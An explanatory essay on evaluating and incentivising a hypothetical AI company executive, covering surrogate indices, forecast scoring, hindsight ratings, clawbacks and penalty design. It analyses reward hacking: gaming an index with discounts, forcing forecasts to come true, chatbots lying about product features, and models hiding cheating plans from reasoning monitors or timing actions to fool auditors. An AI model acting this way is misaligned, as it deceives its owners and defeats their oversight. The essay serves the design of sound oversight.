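A developer can replace the invented numbers with estimates from a small pilot. A few dozen full-length runs give an estimate of σ, and a few dozen pairs branched from shared points show how strongly the paired results correlate. The board then has to choose d, the smallest effect it wants the system to learn. Halving d quadruples the number of runs required, so catching $1m mistakes takes about twelve times as many runs as catching the $3.4m support cut.

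The developer can then compare the total with what the longer period is worth. At $4.9m, three-year training would cost the pump maker more than the $4.5m gain from its research on a new pump. A developer that sells the same system to 100 companies would spend $49,000 per company. Before paying for any of these runs, the developer should test the simulator's three-year forecasts against past results.

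## Judging the executive before the long-run return is known

The pump maker's board can't wait ten years to decide whether to keep, change or retrain its AI executive. After two years it will have eight quarterly returns, which are almost no evidence of skill, but it will know a lot about customers, orders, staff and products. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a cancer drug prolongs life. They can measure tumours long before they can compare survival, so they use tumour size as a surrogate measure. A board has several such measures, and they may conflict.

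### Combining early measures into one prediction

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early measures by how well they predict the late result. Their method needs an experiment, which shows who received a treatment and what happened soon afterwards, and a set of older records, which contain both the early measures and the late result. It has three steps:

1. Use the older records to work out how to predict the late result from the early measures.
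2. Apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment. The predicted value is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average index of those who received the treatment with the average of those who didn't.

If the prediction is a weighted sum, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight and adding the results. For a company, the treatment could be a new version of the AI executive, the early measures could be customer retention and order backlog after one year, and the late result could be the company's value after five years.

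The method relies on three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness means that the companies with the new version don't differ in hidden ways from those without it. A developer can ensure this by assigning the version at random, but not by selling it to whichever boards want it.
- Surrogacy means that everything the treatment does to the late result passes through the early measures. Two companies with the same early figures must have the same expected value in year five, whichever version runs them.
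- Comparability means that the early measures predict the late result equally well in the older records and in the experiment. The World Bank's Development Impact blog gives the example of judging job training in Guatemala with employment records from Mexico, where this would be doubtful.

The surrogacy assumption is especially hard to satisfy here because the executive stays in charge. Its decisions in year three affect the company's value in year five but can't show up in retention measured at the end of year one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, describes the same problem with permanent changes to platforms' services. A surrogate index is therefore better suited to judging decisions the executive has already made than to predicting how it will behave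 later.

### Nine years of job training in six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had assigned people to it at random, and records covered the next nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the late results for one county, Riverside, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were not. They estimated the link between early and late results using data on 13,725 people in three other places, then applied it to Riverside's first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records.

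| Estimate of the programme's average effect over nine years | Employment rate | Quarterly earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual result | +6.4 points | +$249 |
| Surrogate index after six quarters | +6.1 points | +$239 |
| Simple average of the first six quarters | +11.7 points | +$327 |

The simple average is much too high because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early effect that faded. The index allowed for this because the other records showed how much an early job is worth over nine years. But the index still needed more than a quarter or two of data, since after one quarter it put the employment effect at only 1.1 points.

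Athey and colleagues could then check the assumptions against the late results. Surrogacy passed the test at six quarters. Comparability failed, because people with the same early record had later employment about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere. The estimate may still have been accurate because this gap affected people inside and outside the programme about equally and so cancelled in the comparison.

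A board won't have the late results, and without them it can't tell from the two sets of data whether the assumptions hold. When Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data were consistent with any employment effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The range was −7.6 to +19.4 points when they dropped comparability instead. In both cases, the data couldn't show whether the programme helped.

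### Hundreds of online experiments

Online companies can check such predictions far more often because they run thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 variants of the company's personalisation algorithms. It uses the first 14 days of each experiment to predict the average result over 63 days.

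The 14-day prediction and the full 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the variants that looked worth launching based on the prediction, 79% also did based on the full result, and none proved significantly harmful. The prediction identified 65% of the variants that looked worth launching based on the full result.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the full results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always answered "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. (The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reports no significant effect in about 86.5% of the early predictions, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.) The 14 days also make up 22% of the period being predicted. A board that used one year to predict the following nine would have a much harder task.

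Missing a third of the good variants matters little to Netflix, because shorter experiments let it test more variants. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up the loss. A company with one AI executive can't compensate by running more tests.

Sigerson and colleagues report that early and late effects usually point in the same direction, and that the early value of a measure is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. The exceptions they list include some pricing experiments, changes to content quality, and aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. In one of their cases, Facebook removed some of the quality checks from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An AI executive controls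 prices and quality, so the exceptions cover some of its most important decisions.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, found a more basic problem when they used 20 days of data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects at day 55. If surrogacy and comparability both hold and the relationships are linear, the effect of a change should develop over time in the same way as the underlying measure. A joint test rejected this (p = 0.000023). They instead propose skipping customer-level data and learning directly from past experiments how early effects turn into late ones, using only the experiments most similar to the new one.

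That requires at least as many past experiments as there are early readings, and preferably many more. The pump maker has no such collection of experiments. A developer whose system runs 40 companies could build one for repeated decisions, such as price changes, but not for new plants.

### How a discount breaks the prediction

Suppose the pump maker's board builds an index from the records of several hundred similar companies run by human managers. The index predicts the change in the company's five-year value from four measures taken after one year. All the numbers are invented.

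| Measure | Weight | Executive's effect | Predicted change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer retention | +$0.8m per point | +2 points | +$1.6m |
| Order backlog | +$0.5m per week of sales | +3 weeks | +$1.5m |
| Staff turnover | −$0.3m per point | +4 points | −$1.2m |
| Warranty claims per 100 pumps | −$1.5m per claim | −0.4 claims | +$0.6m |
| Total | | | +$2.5m |

The board now makes this total the executive's reward. The executive finds that giving every customer a 3% discount raises retention by another five points, which adds $4.0m to the index. On sales of $60m a year, the discount costs $1.8m a year, or $7.4m over five years in present value.

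Under human managers, customers mostly stayed because the pumps were reliable and the service was good. Those qualities also brought in new customers and supported full prices, so retention predicted more value than it caused. Suppose only $0.3m of the $0.8m per point comes from sales to customers who stay. The discount then earns $1.5m and costs $7.4m, so the company loses $5.9m while the executive's score rises by $4.0m.

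Adding profit margin to the index may fix only part of the problem. Once its cost is counted, the 3% discount lowers the index by $3.4m, so the executive no longer wants it. But the executive may find that a 1% discount, costing $2.5m, has nearly the same effect on retention. The index would then rise by about $1.5m while the company lost about $1.0m. An agent that searches hard for ways to raise the index will tend to find the cases where the index is wrong. If discounts stop raising the index, it could try long contracts that keep unhappy customers from leaving.

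Athey and colleagues describe the same failure in advertising. Clicks predict purchases when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring time spent on the website reduces the error but may not remove it. One workshop participant described a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days. The notification raises activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60.

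Weights estimated from companies run by human managers may not hold under an AI that optimises the measure, even if the records are accurate and plentiful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues generally that a past correlation doesn't show that maximising the measure maximises the goal, and that a measure needs testing under the kind of optimisation it will guide. Human managers also rarely pushed retention to extremes, so the records contain few companies like the one the AI may create.

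The measure doesn't always fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the goal as the measure plus a discrepancy. As an agent pushes the measure to very high values, the goal may keep rising or may fall as low as it can go, depending on how the discrepancy behaves. The board can look for early signs of a fall in its records by checking whether value still rises with retention among the companies that retain the most customers.

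A well-built surrogate index can also be a better target than early revenue. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for choosing which customers to treat. Rules trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the existing policy, while estimates from the surrogate index soon matched the effect on 18-month revenue.

### Grading the executive's forecasts

The board can also ask the executive to state in advance what it expects to happen, much as Claude Fable 5 forecast its cash for the final weeks of CEO-Bench. The board then needs a proper scoring rule, which is one that gives the forecaster its best expected score for reporting what it really believes. A simple example is a penalty of

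(forecast − result)².

The expected penalty is the variance of the result plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the true average. The forecaster can't reduce the variance by changing its forecast, so it does best to report the average it expects. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the forecast is a probability, the result is 1 or 0, and the penalty is called the Brier score. A bonus for beating the forecast isn't proper, because it encourages low forecasts.

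Forecasts reveal some errors much sooner than TSR does. Suppose 400 of the pump maker's customers come up for renewal each quarter, and the executive expects 95% to renew after a cut to customer support. The true rate is 90%. If the forecast were right, chance alone would rarely move the number of renewals by more than about 9, so a shortfall of 20 is clear evidence of a mistake within one quarter. With the weights above, those five points are worth $4m, or 4% of the company's value. A single year's return varies by about 16% even after the board subtracts the returns of peers, so it would hide an error of that size. (This assumes that customers decide independently. A recession could make many leave at once.)

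Small differences in skill take much longer to detect. *Foresight Arena* (2026) simulated forecasting agents that each made about 350 predictions over 50 rounds. That was enough to tell a forecaster from random guessing, but not to confirm the best agents' small advantage over the market. Ranking those agents confidently would take several years. Forecast scores also revealed which simulated agents were only copying the market price with added errors, but trading profits would not have.

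The choice of scoring rule matters if the developer trains on the scores. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a language model with five different proper rules, on news questions that took 7 to 90 days to resolve. Most of the trained versions improved on the original model. Although all five rules reward honesty in theory, they produced forecasters with different strengths. Even 90 days is short for a company, and accuracy over a quarter may be a poor guide to accuracy over five years.

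### When the executive can make its forecast come true

Proper scoring rules usually assume that the forecaster can't influence the result. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. The assumption fails for an AI executive because its daily decisions influence the results it forecasts.

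Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of renewing. An honest forecast of 50% has a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not the customer renews. If the executive forecasts 0% and then treats the customer so badly that they leave, its penalty is zero. More generally, it can improve its score by avoiding anything unpredictable, including the research on a new pump. It can also spend money to make a forecast come true. If it forecast 360 renewals and only 352 seem likely, it can offer eight more customers discounts that cost more than their business is worth.

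The board can limit this by giving the forecast score little weight compared with the reward for the company's value. Suppose the customer is worth $50,000 and the board deducts w dollars for each point of Brier penalty. Driving the customer away saves the executive 0.25w and costs the company $25,000 on average, so the executive gains only if w is above $100,000. For a customer worth $1,000 the threshold is $2,000, so a weight that is safe for large customers may not be safe for small ones.

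Theory is only partly helpful here. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that influence the outcome just by being announced. They show that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from what the forecaster believes. For yes-or-no questions where this influence is limited, one can design rules that bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to an accurate one. This is impossible with more than two possible outcomes, as in a forecast of cash. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper rules can reward manipulation and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it, in a model that includes audits. An executive has more power than these forecasters because it can act on the company as well as announce a number.

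Human executives appear to do something similar when they pass up profitable investments to meet earnings targets, but for AI executives the concern is still theoretical. The safer course is to use forecast scores to find mistakes but not to set the reward. A separate model, given the same records but no control over the company, could make forecasts for comparison. If the executive's forecasts are far more accurate than that model's, the board should check what the executive did just before each deadline.

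### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Boards will also judge an AI executive by whether its plans sound convincing. If a developer trains the system on those judgements, it may learn to write convincing plans instead of good ones. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with shopping advice. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on ratings that people give straight after a conversation. The rater must guess how the advice will turn out, and the model can influence that guess. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the rater sees a simulation of what happened after the customer followed the advice, and only then rates it.

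In the main test, a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer couldn't. The customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. The training ratings came from a larger language model playing the customer. As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked.

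Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

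The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a board that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser.

A developer could copy this design by simulating three years of the company under each of the executive's plans and showing the board the result before it rates the plan. The simulator must not take its assumptions from the executive's presentation. Liang and colleagues argue that even a flawed simulator removes the incentive to mislead the rater, as long as its errors don't depend on what the model told the rater. But the executive could still learn to exploit those errors, as in any simulator. A business plan is also much harder to simulate than the shopping test, where a product either has the feature or lacks it. Liang and colleagues accept that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulation.

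### Choosing measures and holding some back

A board could put these methods together as follows.

1. List the ways in which the executive's decisions affect long-run value, and choose at least one early measure for each. Include what it costs to move the measure, such as the discounts behind higher retention. Sigerson and colleagues' experts prefer simple combinations, because people stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved.
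2. Estimate the weights, from experiments if possible. In a 21-month experiment at the radio service Pandora, estimates from records alone were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.
3. Test the index on something already known, for instance by predicting third-year results from first-year measures at companies whose third year is over.
4. Put some of the measures in the reward and hold the others back. The pump maker might reward cash, retention and backlog, and hold back warranty claims and an independent survey of customers.
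5. Keep a few long comparisons running, such as one sales region that stays on the old support policy for several years. The workshop's experts agreed that nobody can validate an index without at least some long experiments.
6. Recheck the weights each year, and again whenever the developer installs a new version of the executive.

The held-back survey could help detect the discount's effect on retention. Suppose that in past records, each one-point rise in retention came with a one-point rise in the share of customers who would recommend the company. If retention rises five points, the board should expect that share to rise five points too. If it surveys all 1,600 customers, chance accounts for a change of only about two points from year to year, so no rise would strongly suggest that customers are staying for some other reason.

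The survey stays useful only if it is not part of the executive's objective. Even then, if the executive can find out that the board will replace it whenever the survey result falls, it still has a reason to influence the survey. The board can reduce this risk by having an outside firm collect the data and by changing some of the questions each year.

The board can model its rechecks on Netflix's. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared its old early measure with a new one on 123 past experiments, judging both by its main long-run measure, before it adopted the new one. A board has far fewer results to work with. Over five years, luck moves one company's return by about 36%, even after the board subtracts the returns of peers. Averaged over 40 independent companies, the effect of luck is still nearly 6%. If all 40 had offered the 3% discount,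 the index would have been wrong by $9.9m at each $100m company, yet their five-year returns would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The board should therefore recheck the index against the cash that discounted customers brought in as well as against shareholder return.

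## Deferring and reclaiming reward

A board that rechecks its early measures will sometimes find in year four that it overrated its executive in year one. If the executive is human, the board may still be able to correct the pay. Besides delayed vesting and clawback, it can use escrow and malus. In escrow, a third party holds the cash or shares until a set date or until an audit is complete. Malus means cancelling an award before the company has paid it, so it works only if some pay is deferred.

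### What US companies must recover

Nearly all companies listed in the United States had to adopt a clawback policy by 1 December 2023, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards Requiring Nearly All Listed Companies*. The policies must follow Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in October 2022. Under the SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a company must recover pay when it has to restate its accounts because of a material error. The requirement includes "little r" restatements, where the error was too small to matter in the earlier accounts but would distort the current year's if the company left it uncorrected or corrected it entirely in that year.

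The company recovers the difference between what executives received and what they would have received on the corrected figures. Suppose a bonus is 2% of profit, and the company reported $20m but had earned $15m. The executive received $400,000 instead of $300,000 and owes the full $100,000, even if they have already paid tax on it. If the company pays the bonus only when profit reaches $18m, the executive owes the entire $400,000.

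Mayer Brown (2022) calls recovery "no-fault", so an executive who knew nothing about the error still has to repay. The company can't compensate executives for what they lose. It can forgo recovery only in a few cases, such as when outside help would cost more than the amount to be recovered. The policy covers pay received in the three completed financial years before the company had to restate. For a company that uses calendar years, a restatement in March 2027 would cover pay received from 2024 through 2026.

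A company can only estimate how much of a TSR-based award to reclaim, because nobody knows what the share price would have been with correct accounts. According to Mondaq (2023), the company must make a reasonable estimate, document it and give the documents to its stock exchange. Suppose an award pays $20,000 per percentage point of TSR and the share price rose from $50 to $60. If correct accounts would have left the price between $52 and $57, the executive owes between $120,000 and $320,000.

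The restatement trigger misses most short-termism. When the pump maker cuts customer support (Project A), the $3m saving is real and the accounts are correct, so there is nothing to restate and Rule 10D-1 would recover nothing. The sales forecast that inflated its share price would not normally lead to a restatement either, because it was about the future.

Clawback requirements were among the areas for possible reconsideration at a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) roundtable in June 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026). The narrower proposal that followed on 13 November 2026 would reduce what companies disclose about clawbacks and remove the related check boxes from annual report covers. Baker Botts' *Less Is More?* (2026) says that the policy requirements would not change and would still cover all executive officers. Existing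 disclosure rules remain in force for now. If the SEC adopts the proposal in 2027, companies with calendar years will first have to use the new rules in their 2029 proxy statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

### Shorter deferral for British bankers

The UK has relaxed its rules further, though only for banks and similar firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior managers from seven years to four. The regulator had first proposed five. Some senior managers previously had to wait until year three for any of their deferred bonus, but payments can now start after one year. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest.

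The table shows how the strictest old rules and the new rules affect a senior manager's £1m bonus, assuming the bank pays equal instalments as early as it can.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Years in which it is paid | 3 to 7 | 1 to 4 |
| Still unpaid just after the third anniversary | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| Total unpaid for a manager who earns £1m every year | £3.0m | £1.17m |

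The last row matters because UK banks may cut any unpaid bonus, even one earned in a different year from the misconduct. Regulators also expect banks to freeze payments to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut. A long-serving manager therefore still has more than a year's bonus at risk, but much less than before.

The PRA partly based its choice on how long problems at banks took to emerge. In its internal analysis, 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking emerged within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. After three years, most problems are therefore still hidden, but most of the deferred bonus has been paid. The PRA argues that freezing payments and cutting other bonuses deal adequately with this risk, and that shorter deferral makes UK banks more competitive. Banks can choose longer periods. They may also apply the new terms to bonuses they awarded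 earlier but haven't finished paying, so a manager's horizon can shorten after they have made the decisions.

Under the same reforms, banks should consider cutting the pay of managers further up the reporting line when something goes wrong. A company could do the same with the people who write an AI executive's instructions and approve its largest decisions, since they have pay that can be cut even if the system doesn't.

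### Evidence from voluntary clawbacks

Many American companies adopted clawbacks before they had to, and researchers compared them with similar companies that didn't. *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior* (Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen and colleagues, 2012) found that restatements became less common after adoption. Auditors also charged lower fees and reported fewer serious weaknesses in companies' internal controls, as one would expect if they thought the accounts had become more reliable.

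*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), by the same researchers, found that after adopting clawbacks, companies flattered their profits less through accounting entries and more through changes to the business itself, such as cutting research spending. The total amount of earnings management didn't fall. The shift was strongest at companies under pressure to meet short-term targets, such as those with many short-term investors. Their return on assets and share performance improved at first, but the improvement reversed after three years.

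A company that chooses to adopt a clawback may also be tightening its controls in other ways. Matching it with similar companies can't fully separate the clawback's effect from the effect of those other changes. Fewer restatements could also mean that executives resist corrections that would cost them money. *Why Do Restatements Decrease in a Clawback Environment?* (2015), Jonathan Pyzoha's experiment with financial executives, supports this possibility. Executives with more incentive pay at stake were less willing to accept an auditor's proposed restatement, unless the auditor was of high quality.

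For an AI executive, the shift to real activity is the most worrying result. If the board audits only the accounts and forecasts, it removes the reward for a misleading forecast but leaves the reward for cutting customer support. Training will then favour the cut, which may do more lasting harm than the misleading forecast. The audit needs to cover operating decisions as well.

Wells Fargo's board cancelled or reclaimed about $135m of pay awarded to two executives after employees opened accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. In September 2016 it cancelled about $41m of unvested shares held by the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $19m held by Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network. In April 2017 it reclaimed another $28m from Stumpf and cancelled $47m of Tolstedt's share options. About $107m of the total came from awards that the two hadn't yet cashed in. The bank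 didn't have to restate its accounts, so a policy that did only what Rule 10D-1 requires would have recovered nothing.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an executive gains G by deceiving the board, and the board finds out with probability p. If the executive only has to return the gain, the deception still pays (1 − p)G on average. With p at 0.25, that is 0.75G. To make it unprofitable, the board needs a further penalty F large enough that

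p × (G + F) > G, or F > G × (1 − p)/p.

If p is 0.25, F must exceed 3G. This assumes the executive cares only about the average result. A human who dislikes risk would need a smaller penalty.

Delay makes the required penalty larger. If the executive receives G now, and the repayment and penalty come k quarters later, they count for only γᵏ of their size. The condition becomes

F > G × [1/(pγᵏ) − 1].

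With γ at 0.9 per quarter, a penalty imposed three years later keeps about 28% of its weight (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The table gives the smallest penalty that works when imposed after three years, in addition to returning the gain.

| Chance of discovery | No discounting | γ = 0.981 (the owners' rate) | γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0.3G | 2.5G |
| 50% | 1G | 1.5G | 6.1G |
| 25% | 3G | 4.0G | 13.2G |
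| 10% | 9G | 11.6G | 34.4G |

An agent trained with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 will deceive the board even if it is certain to be caught, unless the penalty is more than two and a half times the gain.

Escrow removes the effect of delay. If the executive doesn't receive G until after the audit, the gain and the penalty arrive together, and γ reduces both equally. With a 25% chance of discovery, the required penalty goes back to 3G, however impatient the executive is. Escrow doesn't change the 75% chance that nobody finds out.

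The British bankers' unpaid bonuses can serve as F, the amount at risk. If the bank detects a quarter of deceptions and recovers the gain from those as well as withholding the bonuses, £3.0m at risk deters a deception worth up to £1m to the manager, and £1.17m deters one worth up to £390,000. These figures ignore discounting.

The board can also raise p, the chance of catching a deception. Checking half of all large decisions, with a 50% chance of spotting a deception in each, gives the 25% used here. Checking all of them would cut the required penalty from 3G to G. Raising p is often better than raising the penalty, because audits sometimes find fault with honest projects. If the penalty is $30m and this happens to 2% of honest projects, the executive expects to lose $0.6m on each honest project and will turn down good projects worth less than that.

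If the executive's score is the sum of quarterly excess returns over a long period, the fall in share price when investors discover a false gain already removes that gain from the score. The board still needs an audit for false gains that investors won't discover before scoring ends, and for an executive that discounts future returns more steeply than the owners do.

### Penalties in training

A human executive can lose only what they own or are owed, so a penalty of 13G may be impossible to collect. During training, an AI executive's reward is a number, so the developer can subtract any amount. After deployment, the AI is harder to penalise than a human, because it has no savings and subtracting points from its record has no effect unless something connects the record to its behaviour.

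A chief executive may make different decisions after reading a clawback policy, even without ever having lost pay. A clawback can affect a trained system's decisions in two ways. If late penalties lowered the system's reward during training, it may have learned to avoid the decisions that led to them. If its instructions describe the clawback, it may consider the penalty when it reasons about a decision. Weaker language models do this unreliably and may ignore a stated penalty, as they did a stated deadline. If neither happens, the clawback has no effect on the system's decisions.

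Even in training, a penalty large enough to make deception unprofitable on average may not discourage it. GRPO, the group-comparison method, divides each run's credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has four runs, two honest and two deceptive. An honest run earns 0 and an undetected deception earns $10m. A detected one loses the gain and pays a $40m penalty. With a 25% chance of detection, deception loses $2.5m on average, so training should discourage it, but the table shows a different result.

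| Deceptive runs caught | Chance | Average credit for deception under GRPO | Same, without dividing by the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 56% | +1.0 | +$5.0m |
| One | 38% | −0.4 | −$7.5m |
| Both | 6% | −1.0 | −$20.0m |
| Average | | +0.35 | −$1.25m |

GRPO encourages deception here because a huge penalty also makes the standard deviation huge, and dividing by that deviation shrinks the penalty back to an ordinary size. Increasing the penalty can't fix this, since even an unlimited one leaves the average at about +0.28. The developer can leave out the division, as some versions of GRPO do, or catch deceptions more often.

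Deceptions are much easier to catch in simulation than in a real company. The simulator contains the true state of the business, so the scoring program can check every run. With the chance of detection, p, close to 1, the developer needs only a small penalty beyond removing the gain, provided it applies the correction to the run's total score using the owners' discount. But the program can check only for deceptions the developer thought of, or gaps between reported and true values that the simulator records.

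### AI counterparts of malus and clawback

A developer or board that discovers an undeserved score has several options. The table shows what each one changes.

| Action | Present behaviour | Future versions | Supplier's incentives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold the training reward until an audit | No | Yes, if training uses the audited score | Only through the cost of waiting |
| Correct stored scores and retrain | Not until the retrained version is installed | Yes | Only through the cost of retraining |
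| Return to an earlier version | Yes, at once | Only if later training starts from it | Slightly, through lost reputation |
| Replace the system | Yes, at once | Only through which systems survive | Yes, through lost business |
| Reclaim fees from the supplier | No | Only if the supplier responds | Yes |

Withholding the training reward is the closest counterpart to escrow. In simulation, a three-year audit requires some extra computing but not a three-year wait. With results from a real company, the developer would have to wait three years before using a score, and might by then have replaced the version of the AI that earned it. As a compromise, the developer could train on early measures immediately but hold back the scores that the audit is most likely to reverse, such as those for cuts to support or research.

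Correcting a stored score resembles clawback, but it doesn't undo what the system learned from the original score. Suppose the developer made 150 training updates, and an audit finds that a score used in the 40th was wrong. To remove its influence, the developer has to return to the version saved after the 39th update and redo the remaining 111. Methods such as GRPO also need new runs for each update, because runs by an older version may no longer show what the current one would do.

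The correction must apply to the original decision. Subtracting the false gain from the system's latest score would penalise its current behaviour for a forecast it made two years ago.

Restoring an earlier version works quickly, but only if that version lacked the fault. It also discards everything useful the system has learned since. If the system keeps notes or rewrites its own instructions, as Skyfall's does, the board has to restore earlier copies of those too. Otherwise the old model could read the newer notes and repeat the same behavior. Restoring an earlier version is more like recalling a faulty product than reclaiming a bonus, because it neither punishes that version nor teaches it anything.

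Replacing the system changes the company's behaviour too, unless the new system has the same fault. That is quite likely if it comes from the same developer. Copies at other companies continue as before unless their boards also act. Announcing the rule in advance can also bring back the short-termism that a threat of dismissal causes.

### Reclaiming fees from the supplier

The company that supplies the AI executive does have money and can respond to the prospect of losing it. Suppose the supplier charges the pump maker $1m a year, and the contract holds half of each payment in escrow for three years. After the first three years, $1.5m is at risk at any time.

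Now suppose the supplier could save $0.4m by skipping its long-run tests, which would let a serious fault through, and the board has a 25% chance of finding the fault in time. The supplier's expected loss is 0.25 × $1.5m, or $0.375m, so skipping the tests is still slightly profitable. Holding the money for four years puts $2m at risk and raises the expected loss to $0.5m, which is more than the supplier would save.

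The supplier can probably spread the cost of those tests over many customers. If 100 companies have the same contract and one discovery lets all of them keep the money, the supplier stands to lose $150m, and testing is clearly worthwhile. But losing that much could bankrupt the supplier and leave all 100 companies without support for the system that runs them, so they might be reluctant to enforce the contract.

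Holding back a supplier's fees works better as a deterrent than as compensation. Holding back $2m doesn't make up for a $10m loss, and a supplier will resist unlimited liability for decisions that a customer's board also approved. Insurance could cover the rest, but a supplier whose insurer pays for everything has less reason to be careful. Rule 10D-1 forbids companies to reimburse executives for pay they lose to clawbacks for much the same reason. A fee contract could similarly require the supplier to bear part of any loss itself.

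The no-fault principle is also useful here. A contract can require the supplier to forfeit the money if an independent audit finds that reported retention was more than three points too high. This is much simpler than requiring proof that the system meant to mislead the board, which would lead to long disputes about what a neural network intended. Under this rule, the supplier will pay for some honest mistakes and will charge higher fees to cover them.

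A supplier that earns a bonus for each good quarter has a reason to train the system to produce good quarters, whatever instructions the owners give it. Any performance fee in the contract should be based on results over the owners' scoring period.

Lawmakers wrote clawback rules for people who receive pay. A listed company that installs an AI executive would still have to apply Rule 10D-1 to the incentive pay of its human executive officers, but the rule doesn't cover training scores. The company would itself have to negotiate any protection involving the supplier's fees.

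### Whether late penalties teach concealment

One objection is that penalizing deception when it is discovered gives the executive a reason to hide the evidence. Suppose the pump maker's executive can gain $10m through deception, but has a 25% chance of being discovered, in which case it loses the $10m and a further $30m. On average it gains nothing. If it can lower the chance of discovery to 5% by hiding the evidence, it gains $8m on average (10 − 0.05 × 40). A larger penalty would make hiding the evidence even more valuable.

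*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence for this in language models. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests by cheating, and it often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning. When they also penalised reasoning that revealed such plans, the model learned to leave them out and often kept cheating. Training had penalised the visible sign of cheating, and removing that sign was easier than doing the task properly. A programming task is much shorter than a three-year business plan, but this mechanism doesn't depend on length.

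The usual reply is that the audit must not depend on what the executive reports. In that experiment, the monitor read text that the model had written. An auditor of the pump maker could instead get payment records from the company's bank, count the stock and have an outside firm interview customers who left. Separate software that the executive can't edit should record the executive's decisions. The auditor should pick decisions to examine at random, after they have been made, so that the executive can't behave well only where it expects a check.

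This reply is good but incomplete, because an executive that runs the whole company affects what outsiders see. It could offer customers discounts shortly before the interviews, or split one large decision into many small ones that the auditor is less likely to pick. If the auditor is another AI from the same supplier, it may overlook the same things as the executive. The developer should therefore keep some audit methods out of training, for the same reason the board holds some measures back from the reward.

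The board can also give the executive a reason to report its own mistakes. Suppose the executive realises that an earlier forecast was wrong and that its score is too high by G. If it reports the error, it loses G but avoids the penalty F. If it stays silent, it expects to lose p × (G + F), which is more than G whenever F is above 3G and p is 0.25. The penalty that deters deception is therefore also enough to make reporting a mistake worthwhile. This fails if the board punishes reported errors in another way, such as by replacing the system after the first one.

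Audits are much better at finding false gains than missed opportunities. If the executive never starts research on the new pump (Project B), the auditor has no inflated score to take back and no misleading record to find. That decision can lower the executive's score only if the score includes the later returns. The auditor could at least ask the executive to log the large projects it rejects, with its forecasts for each, and have someone else assess a random sample.

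## Testing which horizon the executive acts on

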